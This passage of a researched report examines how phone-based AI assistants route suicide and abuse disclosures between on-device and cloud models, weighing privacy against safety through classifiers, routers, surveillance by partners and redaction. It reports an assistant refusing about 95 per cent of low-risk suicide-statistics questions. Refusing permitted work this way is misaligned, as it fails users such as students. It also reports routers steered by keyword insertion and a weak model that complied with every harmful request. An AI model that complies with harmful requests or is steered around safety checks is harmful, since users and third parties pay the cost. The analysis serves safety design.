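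Memory is another constraint. Menta, which is about the size of the smaller MindGuard, used around 3 of an iPhone's 8 gigabytes of working memory. Few phones could comfortably keep a second model of that size running alongside the assistant's own. A manufacturer could instead train a small add-on for the model already on the phone. Zhang and colleagues adjusted only about 0.1 per cent of their base model's parameters, though the suicide results show that this had limited success.

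### What a classifier misses in real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. The users had agreed to share their data for research. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash has two layers of protection. Its chat model is trained to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm and to suggest a crisis line. Separately, a fast classifier checks for the same signs, and if a slower language model confirms them, the app shows a banner with ways to get help.

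To find what the classifier had missed, the team used another language model to judge every conversation four times. Psychologists then read the conversations that only this model had flagged and confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 77 of these, the chat model had offered crisis resources anyway. In the other three, which involved self-harm without suicidal intent, the user received no crisis resources.

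The classifier found 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all of them were real cases, its recall among flagged conversations would be at most 85 per cent. The psychologists did not review these 456, so the classifier's false-alarm rate is unknown.

In a separate check, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing what the software had decided. They found six real cases, and the chat model had offered help in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that failures could affect at most about 0.5 per cent of all conversations. But only 1 per cent of the sample contained a real case, so the failure rate among people who needed help could still be high.

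Ash's chat model caught most of what its classifier missed. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for urges to self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the message, but the chat model used the earlier explanation to interpret it and offered crisis resources. A phone with a small chat model would have the same two layers, but its chat model would probably be weaker, and the explanation of the code might no longer have fit in its short context.

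The chat model's caution would also frustrate a student looking for statistics on suicide. In a test of 30 questions about suicide, it directly answered the least risky ones only about 5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 models always answered them.

### From an alarm to a better answer

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer, also from Sword Health, that uses alarms to change the chat model's reply. A small classifier based on MindGuard first checks each message in the context of the conversation. A reasoning model then reviews the messages it flags, to rule out metaphors and accounts of past events. If the danger seems real, the software gives the chat model instructions based on clinical guidelines, such as which questions to ask and which crisis resources to offer.

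The team tested the layer on 662 artificial conversations, generated from patient profiles based on posts in CRADLE Bench and labelled by five psychologists. The layer caught 92 per cent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the safe ones. Three quarters of the test conversations were dangerous. If only 1 per cent were, as in the random sample from Ash, the layer would raise 92 correct alarms and about 1,500 false ones in 10,000 conversations. It might do better on ordinary messages. On a public set of single prompts, Areias and colleagues found that the reasoning check cut false alarms from 10 per cent of safe prompts to 1.6 per cent, while recall fell by only one percentage point.

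The layer improved the weaker chat model's replies most. Without it, the psychologists' ratings implied that GPT-5-chat responded properly to danger about 63 per cent of the time and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, about 28 per cent. With it, both reached about 88 per cent. These estimates are uncertain by 10 to 20 points or more. The tone of Qwen's replies improved much less, with the estimated share that stayed warm and collaborative rising only from 6 to 11 per cent.

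This suggests that, on a phone, a good detector and clear instructions could make up for much of what a small chat model lacks. But Qwen3.5-27B is about nine times the size of AFM 3 Core. A 3-billion-parameter model may not follow a page of clinical instructions as faithfully, and the instructions would use up part of its short context. Fixed text written by clinicians avoids both problems, though it can't respond to what the user has said.

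## How can a router weigh privacy against safety?

A router that could estimate both the sensitivity and the risk of a message would still need a rule for combining them. Two research systems, PRISM and SafeRoute, each handle only one of the two.

### PRISM: a router that looks for names

*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that protects identifying details. A program on the device first picks out entities such as names, identity numbers, diagnoses, organisations and places. Each category has a weight between 0 and 1, higher for a person's name than for a nationality, and the program adds up the weights of all the entities in the message to get a score. (The paper calls this a risk score, but in the terms used here it measures sensitivity.) If the message also contains a word like "I" or a person's name, the program marks every entity for protection. It would mark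 Tokyo in a request to plan a solo trip there, but not in a question about which country Tokyo is in.

A small trained model then uses the score and the marks to choose one of three routes. Messages with little sensitive content go to the cloud unchanged, and the most sensitive ones stay with the on-device model. Messages in between take a collaborative route. The device randomly replaces the marked entities and sends the altered message to the cloud model, which returns a "sketch", an outline of at most 100 tokens. The on-device model combines the sketch with the original message to write the answer. In one example, the device replaces "Tokyo" with "Emma" in a request to plan a trip. The cloud model outlines sightseeing and meals, and the on-device model can restore Tokyo from the original message.

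The replacement uses a method called randomised response. If there are K possible values, the device keeps the true one with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1), and otherwise picks one of the others at random. It does this once for the category, so a city can be replaced by a person, and once for the value within the category. The number ε is the privacy budget. With a total budget of 1, any output is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely under one true value as under another, which limits what an observer can infer. Zhan and colleagues mainly used 0.3 for the category and 0.7 for the value. If there were ten categories, a number chosen here for illustration, the device would keep the true one about 13 per cent of the time. In their formula, a larger budget weakens protection because the device keeps the true value more often, although they describe it as strengthening protection.

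This guarantee covers only the marked entities. The rest of the message reaches the cloud as the user wrote it.

Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge, with a laptop as the device. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. The cloud model alone averaged 8.14, PRISM 6.88 and the on-device model alone 5.09. PRISM took 7.9 seconds per answer, compared with 5.1 for the cloud model and 17.8 for the on-device model, and used less than half as much laptop energy as the on-device model. PRISM's average includes prompts that it sent to the cloud unchanged, so its answers to sensitive prompts may have averaged less than 6.88. The test had no set of messages from people in crisis.

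The adult who writes at one in the morning says "I" and names an employer and a psychiatrist, so PRISM would mark both names. With invented weights of 0.9 for a person and 0.4 for an organisation, the score would be 1.3. Zhan and colleagues give no cut-off that would show which route PRISM would choose for that score. If PRISM kept the message on the phone, the small model would answer alone. If it chose collaboration, the cloud would probably receive different names for the employer and psychiatrist, but the message would still reveal that the writer does not want to be alive and once attempted suicide.

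Without the two names, the score would probably be zero, the same as for a question about the boiling point of water, and the router would presumably send the whole message to the cloud. That might be reasonable, since a message without names is harder to trace, but the danger would not have affected the decision. Adding the psychiatrist's name could move the message from the strongest model to the weakest, even though it makes the message no less dangerous.

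### SafeRoute: a router that looks for hard cases

In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) try to use a large, slower guard model only where it would improve on a small one. The two models are versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. They ran both on examples with known labels and marked an example as hard if only the large one classified it correctly. They then trained a small network to predict which examples were hard, using the numbers that the small guard computes just before its verdict. These numbers carry some information about when the small guard is likely to be wrong. Hard examples were rare, so they added seven paraphrases of each training example.

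In use, the small guard processes every message. If the network's score is above a threshold, the large guard makes the decision instead.

On one test set, the small guard had an F1 score of 0.67 and the large guard 0.71. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.) A perfect router would have reached 0.81 while using the large guard for only 5 per cent of the examples. It would have beaten the large guard because the small guard is right on some examples that the large one gets wrong.

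SafeRoute identifies the hard cases imperfectly, with an F1 score that averaged 0.50 across six test sets. A simpler method, which calls the large guard whenever the small one is uncertain, averaged 0.35, and standard corrections to the small guard's confidence lowered that score to between 0.17 and 0.29. Even so, SafeRoute's verdicts were about as accurate overall as the large guard's, and it took less time. Lee and colleagues ran both guards on one server, so escalation added time but exposed no data. They tested the guards on harmful requests and answers, so the results don't show how well the method would work on disclosures.

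SafeRoute would ignore the names in the night-time message. The wish not to be alive is explicit, so the small guard would probably flag it without needing correction from the large guard, and the check would end on the phone. A vaguer message, such as one about feeling overwhelmed by work lately, would be more likely to go to the large guard. This is sensible for detection, because the clearest disclosures don't need a second check. But they may still need a better answer than the on-device model can write, and SafeRoute chooses only which model checks the message.

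### Fixed limits or one weighted loss?

A designer could combine both kinds of router on a phone in several ways. One is a fixed privacy limit. The router applies the privacy rule first, which keeps the night-time message on the phone, and then picks the safest remaining option. This limit is easy to explain to users, and it still works if the danger detector fails. But it makes no exception for danger, even when the phone is almost certain that someone's life is at risk.

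Under a fixed safety limit, the router applies the safety rule first, so the night-time message goes to the cloud. The router then picks the most private way to send it, perhaps with the names replaced. But a router can rarely establish that a message is harmless. If the designer will accept almost no missed crises, the phone may have to send a large share of all conversations to the cloud.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a framework that would apply both limits at once. They score a whole system, including its router and any human reviewers, by the value it delivers minus its costs. The costs include failures that have a reasonable price, such as a refund paid in error. The system must also keep the probability of each severe failure below a set limit, and these failures are not counted in the score. The paper's two examples of severe failures, a severe clinical error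 and the disclosure of sensitive personal data, are close to the two harms at stake in the night-time message.

RADE is a conceptual proposal without experiments, and its limits may be impossible to meet together. Suppose the on-device model mishandles 30 per cent of crises, the safety limit allows 10 per cent, and the privacy limit forbids sending disclosures off the device. No router can satisfy both limits, so someone has to relax one, and deciding how far still requires comparing the two harms.

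A weighted loss makes this comparison openly. Let p be the probability that a message comes from someone in crisis, D the harm that the cloud would avert if so, and C the cost of exposing the message. Keeping the message on the device adds an expected harm of p × D. Sending it costs C, whether or not the crisis is real. Sending the message therefore does less harm when

p × D > C, which is the same as p > C / D.

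With invented values of D = 200 and C = 1, the phone should escalate when the probability of a crisis exceeds 0.5 per cent. If a private cloud cuts C to 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.05 per cent.

D counts only the reduction in expected harm from using the cloud. Suppose a badly handled crisis does 1,000 units of harm, and the cloud lowers the chance of bad handling from 40 to 20 per cent. D is then 200. If a better on-device model narrowed that gap to two percentage points, D would be 20, and with C = 1 the threshold would rise to 5 per cent. C also varies between messages. Naming the employer and psychiatrist might raise it from 1 to 10, which with D = 200 would also put the threshold at 5 per cent. The night-time message is so explicit that p is almost certainly above 5 per cent, so the weighted rule would send it to the cloud.

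The fixed limits are extreme cases of the same rule. A privacy limit sets C to infinity above a certain sensitivity, and a safety limit sets C to zero once the risk is high enough.

### The phone decides what the cloud sees

All of these rules except a pure privacy limit need an estimate of the danger. The phone has to make that estimate, because sending the message to the cloud for one would already expose it. The weaker detector on the phone therefore determines which messages reach the stronger one in the cloud.

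The system's recall is the phone's recall multiplied by the cloud's recall on the crises it receives, so it can't exceed the phone's. If the phone catches 90 per cent of crises and a cloud guard confirms 95 per cent of those, the system catches 85.5 per cent. A perfect cloud guard would raise this only to 90 per cent, because the remaining crises never leave the phone.

The missed crises would also tend to be the subtle ones, where a stronger model could help most. The threshold doesn't protect against underestimated risk. If the true probability of a crisis is 30 per cent but the phone's estimate is 0.01 per cent, the rule keeps the message on the device.

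SafeRoute tries to avoid this problem by predicting the small guard's mistakes. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the router information from the large guard. This made the router more accurate, but the system became slower than running the large guard every time. In a hybrid assistant, this approach would also fail to protect privacy, because the large guard would have to receive the message before the router could decide whether to send it.

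A designer can raise this limit in other ways. The phone can keep checking the conversation as it develops, so that it can catch a crisis it missed in an earlier message. It can also give users a button to request the stronger model, even when the detector has flagged nothing. Sending the cloud a random sample of unflagged conversations would help much less, because a 1 per cent sample would catch only about 1 per cent of the missed crises, and nearly everyone whose conversation it exposed would be in no danger. The limit also applies only to what the cloud can catch. The on-device chat model may still respond well to a crisis that its detector missed, as Ash's chat model usually did.

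### A million conversations

The most direct way to raise the phone's recall is to make its detector more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of one million conversations involve a crisis. These figures are invented, but the rate is similar to OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent for weekly ChatGPT users. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the detector does not flag.

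| Detector setting | Recall | Specificity | Crises sent | Harmless conversations sent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Lenient | 98% | 95% | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Send everything | 100% | 0% | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

Even with a specificity of 99 per cent, about eleven of every twelve conversations that the strict detector sends are harmless. The lenient detector finds 80 more crises but sends 40,040 more conversations, or about 500 for each extra crisis. It is the better choice only if the harm averted in one crisis outweighs about 500 exposures. With D = 200 and C = 1, that harm equals only 200 exposures, so the designer should choose the strict setting. If a private cloud cuts C to 0.1, the harm averted equals 2,000 exposures, and the lenient setting is better. Sending everything would find the last 20 crises, but would require sending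 about 47,000 more conversations for each one, which is too many even with the private cloud.

These calculations assume that an alarm leads only to another automatic check, not to a call to the police. A second check can improve precision considerably. If a cloud guard confirmed 95 per cent of the crises it received from the strict detector and cleared 95 per cent of the harmless conversations, 855 crises and about 500 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise to 63 per cent. The other 9,500 harmless conversations would go no further, but the cloud would still have processed them.

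### Can the two harms share a scale?

Many people will think it wrong to measure a crisis and an exposed message in the same units, as the weighted rule does. Abbas and colleagues argue that being able to put a number on a harm doesn't make the number defensible. They think harms to people who did not accept the risk should, by default, be kept under a fixed limit.

But a designer who chooses between the strict and lenient detectors has decided whether catching one more crisis is worth about 500 more exposures, even without writing down any units. The choice doesn't require an exact exchange rate. Someone who would accept around 50 more exposures to catch one more crisis should choose the strict detector, and someone who would accept around 5,000 should choose the lenient one. Only people whose answer is close to 500 need to be more precise.

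Some comparison is therefore unavoidable, but one exchange rate may not suit everybody. C is an average over very unequal outcomes. A value of 1 could stand for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm as large as 1,000, such as losing a job or custody of a child. A soldier or a parent in a custody dispute is much more likely than most users to suffer such a harm. Adding up harms across people also has consequences that some will reject. With D = 200 and C = 1, the rule would give up everything the cloud could do for one person in crisis to spare 201 others an exposure that most of them would never notice.

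Abbas and colleagues suggest two safeguards that would also help with a weighted rule. They want limits on severe harm to hold for each affected group, since a good average can hide a high failure rate in one group, such as speakers of one language. They also don't want the company that runs the system to set the numbers alone, because looser limits and lower estimates of harm make its product look better. If a company counted only its legal costs, D would reflect the lawsuits it expected to lose and omit harm to people who never sue.

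Combining fixed limits with a weighted rule seems more defensible than using either alone. The limits could rule out certain uses of a disclosure, such as advertising, and the weighted rule could decide which of the remaining messages go to an automatic check. The harms being compared would then be closer in severity, because the limits would already have excluded some of the worst consequences of exposure.

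### Do routers respond to danger or to topic?

The threshold also assumes that the phone's estimate of p rises with the danger in a message. Existing routers often respond to something easier to recognise, such as its topic. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested routers meant to send hard questions to a strong model and easy ones to a weak model. One router, trained on people's preferences between answers, sent every simple programming and arithmetic question to the strong model, GPT-4o, but only 20 per cent of the writing tasks. Adding mathematical or coding keywords to questions on other topics switched an average of 98 per cent of them to GPT-4o.

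The same router sent GPT-4o only 4 per cent of a set of 50 harmful requests. It sent the rest to Mistral 7B, which complied with every harmful request in the tests, whereas GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. Commercial routers varied widely. One Amazon router sent 69 per cent of the harmful requests to the stronger of its two models, and another sent 10 per cent.

*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) found that the router RouteLLM sends harassment and self-harm requests to the strong model 19 percentage points less often than comparable requests. Harmful requests differ from disclosures, but a message about despair also looks more like conversation than like code. A hybrid assistant that reused a router built to save money could therefore unintentionally keep disclosures on the phone.

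Routing by topic can work well for ordinary questions. In a test of 14 models, *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that choosing the best model for each type of task closed 61 per cent of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router. Topic is a poorer guide to danger. A router that escalated every message about suicide would send a student's request for statistics to the cloud, but keep on the device a message from someone in danger who never mentions suicide. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) also raises the concern that people may manipulate routers.

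A router that has learned topics is likely to do worse when the topics change. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) used results from 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained predictors to tell from a request's text whether a given model would produce a harmful answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictors scored 0.86 when the training data included requests from the test categories, but 0.65 when those categories were new.

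Under the stable conditions, the router produced less harm on average than even the single model that turned out to be safest on the test data. With new categories, it usually chose one model for every request and typically did no better than the single model a developer would have picked from the training data. Bhatti and Vaddina also show that evaluations can make routers look worse than they are by comparing them with a model chosen in hindsight. With new categories, choosing in hindsight alone lowered the comparison model's rate of harmful answers by 4.5 to 11.3 percentage points, although the effect was large in only one of the seven collections they examined.

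The study concerned harmful requests and a choice among many models, so its figures don't carry over directly to a phone. But a crisis router would face the same kind of change, as users bring slang, languages and dangers missing from its training data. Developers should therefore test it on kinds of disclosure withheld from training, and compare it with sending all such messages to one place. If the router does no better in these tests, a fixed route would be simpler to build and easier for users to understand.

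## Does abuse call for a different route from self-harm?

The case for keeping a disclosure on the phone holds only if no one but the phone's owner reads it. Someone who lives with an abusive partner or parent often can't count on that. They may worry much less about a company's staff or a court than about an abuser who knows their passcode.

In a hypothetical case, a woman writes to her assistant while her husband is at work. She says he goes through her phone most nights, always seems to know where she has been and has started to threaten her. She asks how to stop him tracking her. A router that protects sensitive messages by keeping them on the device would leave this one on the phone he searches.

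### What a partner can read

Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker’s Paradise*, held focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors. They call the attacker a "UI-bound adversary", meaning someone who gets into the victim's phone or account and then uses the same screens as anyone else. Many of the attacks described took little technical skill. Twenty participants described abusers who bought the victim's phone, and 28 described victims who shared their passwords while the relationship was still good. At least 16 said abusers went through victims' devices when the victims weren't looking. All the survivors were women who had come to support centres, so the study shows how abusers get access but not how common each method is.

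Shared accounts let an abuser read a victim's information without touching the phone. One police officer in the study tells survivors with iPhones to get their own iCloud account, because a partner can keep his access through the old one. On a family phone plan, the account holder may also receive bills that list the victim's calls. A one-tap crisis line therefore carries a risk, since the call could appear in the phone's log and later on a bill that the abuser opens.

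Stalkerware, software that someone secretly installs to spy on a phone's user, exposes much more. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV, 2022) warns that it can reveal websites, calls, texts and photos. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) lists screen recorders and keyloggers among abusers' tools. Either could capture the woman's message as she types it, before any router acts, so no choice of model would protect her. NNEDV suggests that people in this position borrow a phone, buy a cheap pay-as-you-go one, or agree a code word with friends in advance.

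Spyware may not be the most common problem, however. Freed and colleagues heard of only three confirmed cases, plus 15 that people suspected because the abuser knew too much. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) also describes abusers who break into accounts or trick their partners into giving them access.

A cloud service can be more private than an on-device assistant if the user's partner looks through their phone. NNEDV explains that most text messages stay on the phone and sometimes sync to other devices. Messages in a website's chat window usually disappear when the user closes the browser, though the browsing history may still show the visit.

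But the cloud service may keep its own copy. Belle Torek, a technology safety specialist at NNEDV, wrote *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* (2025) after the court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. She warns that survivors' questions could come up in court, where opponents often use digital evidence to attack someone's credibility or fitness. US law forbids federally funded victim services to share identifying information without the survivor's written consent, but such rules usually don't cover general chatbots. The woman could hide a chat from her husband and still have it used against her in a custody hearing, so she needs an assistant that saves the chat on neither her phone nor the server.

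### What Siri AI keeps

Apple's new assistant meets only the first of those needs. According to the October 2026 version of Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, PCC does not store the requests it processes. But the Siri app saves the conversation, so a message can remain on the phone after PCC processes it.

Apple also says that PCC analyses a request to decide how best to respond, including whether the device can handle it. At least some of Siri AI's routing therefore seems to happen on the server, after the message has left the phone. People who don't turn on Siri AI keep the older Siri, which does not use PCC and processes requests on the device whenever possible.

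End-to-end encryption prevents Apple from reading the synced history, but a partner could still read it on a family tablet signed in to the woman's account. The partner could also search it for a word such as "shelter". Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* reports that the history syncs by default to every Apple device on the account. According to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*, the app keeps it forever unless the user chooses one year or 30 days. (Both describe test versions, so the defaults may have changed.) When Apple announced Siri AI, it also said that an Apple Watch may automatically suggest continuing a recent conversation, which could reveal the topic to anyone looking at the watch.

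The user can delete a conversation in the Siri app by swiping left. The app doesn't ask for confirmation and has no folder of recently deleted items (Intriago, 2026, *Siri App*), which is inconvenient for most people but useful to someone who has to clear the screen quickly. Turning Siri off deletes the stored transcripts of requests, and a separate iCloud setting stops Siri's personalisation from syncing, but Apple doesn't specify whether either applies to conversations in the Siri app. An abuser who controls the phone's Screen Time settings can block Siri altogether.

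Apple's terms mention no separate lock for the history and no mode that leaves a conversation unsaved. A partner who checks the history every night may notice a missing conversation, so such a mode would help most if many people used it for ordinary reasons. Freed and colleagues suggest hiding some content behind a covert login. Leaving conversations unsaved can also mean losing evidence, such as a record of threats. But the phone may be a poor place to keep evidence, as nine survivors in Freed and colleagues' study said their abuser had found and deleted what they had collected.

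### When correct advice is dangerous

The woman's husband might notice within hours if she took the obvious steps of turning off location sharing and changing her passwords. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) explains that such steps can alert an abuser, destroy evidence or provoke more serious abuse. Diana Freed told KUOW that she doesn't advise survivors to remove a tracking app immediately.

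Tabassum and colleagues took questions from a decade of Reddit posts about stalking and collected answers from Google results, Reddit threads and five chatbots, two of them made for survivors. In the sample they checked by hand, 19.6 per cent of the chatbots' answers contained damaging guidance, compared with 17.3 per cent of web pages and 13.3 per cent of Reddit threads. Every chatbot gave some advice that ignored the risk that the abuser would escalate. One of the survivor chatbots did worse than the general ones on several measures.

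Prakash and colleagues had experts grade answers from two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The experts found 81 per cent of the answers inaccurate, ineffective or incomplete, and 60 per cent lacked a critical safety warning, even though the prompts had stressed survivors' safety. Some of the 114 survivors who reviewed answers found them overwhelmingly long, and some objected that the answers ignored how the abuser might react. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are now old, and newer models may do better.

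Neither study tested on-device models, so neither shows how much a survivor would gain from escalation. The gain may be smaller than for self-harm if the cloud model also tells her to change her passwords immediately. The on-device assistant could give the most important warning itself. Apple's *Personal safety overview* cautions that other people may notice changes to sharing or access. The assistant could show that sentence and suggest planning with an advocate before it gives any advice about settings.

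### Four cases

All four situations below are high in both sensitivity and risk, so the simple privacy and safety rules conflict in each. The table shows which route is better for privacy and which is better for safety once the designer also considers who can open the phone and who is in danger.

| Who is writing | Privacy | Safety | Alert to a parent or household contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult whose partner abuses them | Leave nothing on the phone or a shared account | Escalate if the answer will be better, and warn before any change of settings | **Could increase the danger**, as the contact may be the partner |
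| A child whose parent abuses them | Leave nothing where the parent can see it | Offer a helpline or an adult outside the home | **Could increase the danger**, as the parent would learn of the disclosure |
| Someone worried about another person | Remove that person's name before escalating | Escalate, and urge a call to emergency services if the danger is immediate | **Could increase the danger** if it reaches the other person's home |
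| Someone who may harm another person | Keep on the phone if the local answer is good enough | Escalate, and consider human intervention | **Could protect or provoke**, as the contact may be the intended victim |

The woman's husband may well be the emergency contact saved in her phone, so an assistant that offers to message someone for her should ask whom she trusts now and never send the message without her approval.

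A child has even less control over the phone, because an abusive parent may own it, know the passcode and manage Screen Time. Parents can require approval before a child contacts anyone new in Messages, FaceTime or Phone (Apple, 2026), so an attempt to reach a counsellor could appear as a request on the abuser's screen, unless Apple exempts helplines. Telling the other parent may not be safe either, because the software can't determine whether that parent would protect the child or tell the abuser. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which an abuser gave a phone to a child he shared with the survivor, which let him keep watching the survivor's home after a separation.

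Alerts about self-harm carry the same danger. Some chatbot providers notify parents when a teenager seems at risk, and for many teenagers a parent is the right person to tell. But a child who is being abused at home may write only about hurting themselves and leave out the reason. The detector would classify the message as self-harm, and the alert would go to the abuser. Switching off parental alerts only when a child mentions abuse therefore doesn't make them safe. Letting the child choose a helpline or another adult is safer, though it will fail some children who are too young or too unwell to choose.

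In the third case, a man might write that his sister's boyfriend has threatened to kill her and that she has stopped answering her phone. The boyfriend probably can't open the brother's phone, so a local history is less of a problem. The cloud model can advise the brother without his sister's name. Good advice matters because, as Prakash and colleagues note, earlier research found that advice from people's social networks sometimes made survivors less safe. If the assistant messaged the sister, the boyfriend might read the message first.

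When users say they may hurt someone, keeping their secret puts another person at risk without that person's agreement. This is the strongest case for telling somebody without the user's consent, apart from any legal duty to report. But a man who says he is afraid of what he might do to his wife may be asking for help, and he might not ask if he expected a report. An alert to the household could warn his wife in time, or it could start the argument he was trying to avoid. False alarms are also more serious than with self-harm, since each one would accuse someone of planning violence. A trained person who can ask questions, rather than a classifier, should decide whether to alert anyone.

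Many users who intend harm won't announce it, and an abuser could word a question as a victim would. Tabassum and colleagues identified 2,797 questions from victims and 242 that reflected an intent to abuse, but left the 242 out of their tests. When a question seems to come from an abuser, a model can refuse to help with surveillance without notifying anyone, and an on-device model can do this as well as one on a server can.

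### One detector that tells nobody, and one that would have reported

Apple's Communication Safety feature, which is on by default for users under 18, uses a model on the phone to check images and videos for signs of possible harm to a child. It blurs nudity in Messages and FaceTime, and in 2026 Apple extended it to gore and violence in shared images and videos. If the model finds something, the phone offers the child guidance and the option to contact someone they trust. Apple says it receives neither the images nor any indication that the phone detected something.

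Under the 2021 design, parents who opted in would have received a notification whenever a child under 13 chose to view a blurred photo, MacRumors (2021) reported. Apple later removed the notification, according to MacRumors' *Apple Expanding iPhone's Communication Safety Feature to More Countries* (2023). Since iOS 18, if the family has set a Screen Time passcode, a parent must enter it before a child under 13 can see the picture. The child decides whether to ask, so one who is afraid of the parent can leave the picture blurred without anyone finding out.

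In August 2021 Apple also announced a plan to search users' iCloud photos for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would have compared a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each photo with hashes of known abuse images, and enough matches would have led to a report. Apple paused the plan after heavy criticism and abandoned it in December 2022.

Child-safety groups wanted Apple to go ahead with its plan. AppleInsider reported that Sarah Gardner, who leads the child-safety group Heat Initiative, told Apple the plan had made it a global leader in user privacy. The argument for reporting is that the child in an abuse image usually isn't the person holding the phone, so a warning on the screen doesn't help that child, and the person who collected the image has no reason to seek help. Matching known images also requires less judgement than reading a message, because the software doesn't have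 to interpret what somebody meant.

In *Bugs in our Pockets*, security researchers Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argue that scanning on the user's device can fail, that people can evade it, and that those in power can abuse it. They say that running part of the scan on the phone does not make it secure, because the phone still reveals a match to the authorities. Apple (2023) eventually took a similar view, telling the Heat Initiative that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one type of content could create demand to search for others, including in encrypted messages.

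The objection is an untested prediction, because Apple never launched the system. But detectors do take on new tasks. Communication Safety has expanded from nudity to violence, and the UK government wants phones to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images, according to Help Net Security's *Apple expands what parents can block, approve, and limit*. These changes expose much less information than a reporting system would, because the phone can blur or block a picture without alerting anyone.

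On-device detection protects privacy only while the result stays on the device, whether it checks photos or disclosures of abuse. An on-device classifier that shows a helpline works like Communication Safety. If it sends a label to the provider or a parent, it becomes a reporting system, even if the message never leaves the phone. The classifier would also make more mistakes than image matching, because there is no list of known disclosures to compare a message with.

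An abuser who can open the phone can see even results that never leave it. A stored safety summary would help the assistant keep track of the danger the woman is in, but it would also reveal to her husband what she had said. A crisis banner could do the same if it were still on the screen when he picked up the phone. In her case, the phone should show the help while she is reading, then erase both the message and the label.

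## Can personal details be removed before a request is sent?

Before a phone escalates a message to the cloud, it can remove or disguise the details that would identify the writer. If this works, exposure of the message does less harm, so the phone can reasonably escalate messages it would otherwise have kept.

Suppose the adult in the night-time example writes the following (the wording is invented): "I don't want to be alive any more. Nobody at Brackwell Foods can ever find out. My psychiatrist, Dr Mensah, thinks I'm better. I tried to kill myself six years ago." The phone could redact the message by deleting the names or replacing them with placeholders that show what kind of detail is missing. It could abstract the message into a more general question. Or it could split the task into sub-questions and send only some of them.

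| Method | Text that leaves the phone | What a reader could still infer | How the phone restores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting names | "I don't want to be alive any more. Nobody at (removed) can ever find out. My psychiatrist, (removed), thinks I'm better. I tried to kill myself six years ago." | Everything except the two names | It shows the reply as it is, with phrases such as "your psychiatrist" |
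| Typed placeholders | The same text, with EMPLOYER-1 and DOCTOR-1 in place of the names | The same | Software swaps the names back in |
| Abstraction | "How should one reply to an adult who feels suicidal, has attempted suicide before and fears for their job?" | That the user, or someone close to them, is probably suicidal | The on-device model writes a reply from the advice and the original message |
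| Task splitting | "What helps someone who feels suicidal at night?" and, separately, "Can a psychiatrist tell a patient's employer about their treatment?" | The two topics, and probably that they concern one person | The on-device model combines the answers with what it worked out itself |

Placeholders are the easiest to reverse. If the cloud model suggests an urgent appointment with DOCTOR-1, the software looks up the placeholder in a list on the phone and shows "Dr Mensah". After abstraction or splitting, the small model has to write the final reply, so the reply's tone depends on that weaker model.

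Deleting details can make answers worse. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) found that 88 per cent of GPT-4o mini's answers were at least as good as a reference answer when it was given the full request, but only 77 per cent after redaction. The requests were mostly job applications, business documents and emails, where a company's name can matter to the answer. Such a name matters much less in the night-time message. *Psy-Insight* (2025), which presents counselling conversations for training models, reports that masking real names directly made the trained models worse, so its team used aliases that fitted each person's role. This is a reason to replace details with placeholders rather than delete them.

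*HybridFlow* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits tasks to save time and money rather than to protect privacy. A planner on the device breaks a request into sub-questions and records which ones depend on the answers to others. A small network then estimates how much accuracy the cloud would add to each sub-question relative to the extra time and money, and the system sends the cloud those with a high enough ratio. On four sets of hard reasoning questions, it averaged 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for the large model and 20 per cent for the small one when each reasoned alone, step by step.

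A designer could include sensitivity among the factors that decide whether a sub-question goes to the cloud. But HybridFlow adds every answer to a shared context, so a private detail that the phone handled in one step could reach the cloud in the next. The cloud provider could also link sub-questions that arrive from the same phone within seconds of each other.

### Asking a small model to rewrite the request

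PAPILLON is a form of abstraction. A local model reads the request and writes a new prompt without the personal details, a cloud model answers that prompt, and the local model combines the answer with the original request. Li and colleagues tested it on 237 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. A judge model checked what share of each request's personal details still appeared in the new prompt, and the average of these shares is the leakage rate. The judge also decided whether the final answer was at least as good as ChatGPT's original answer.

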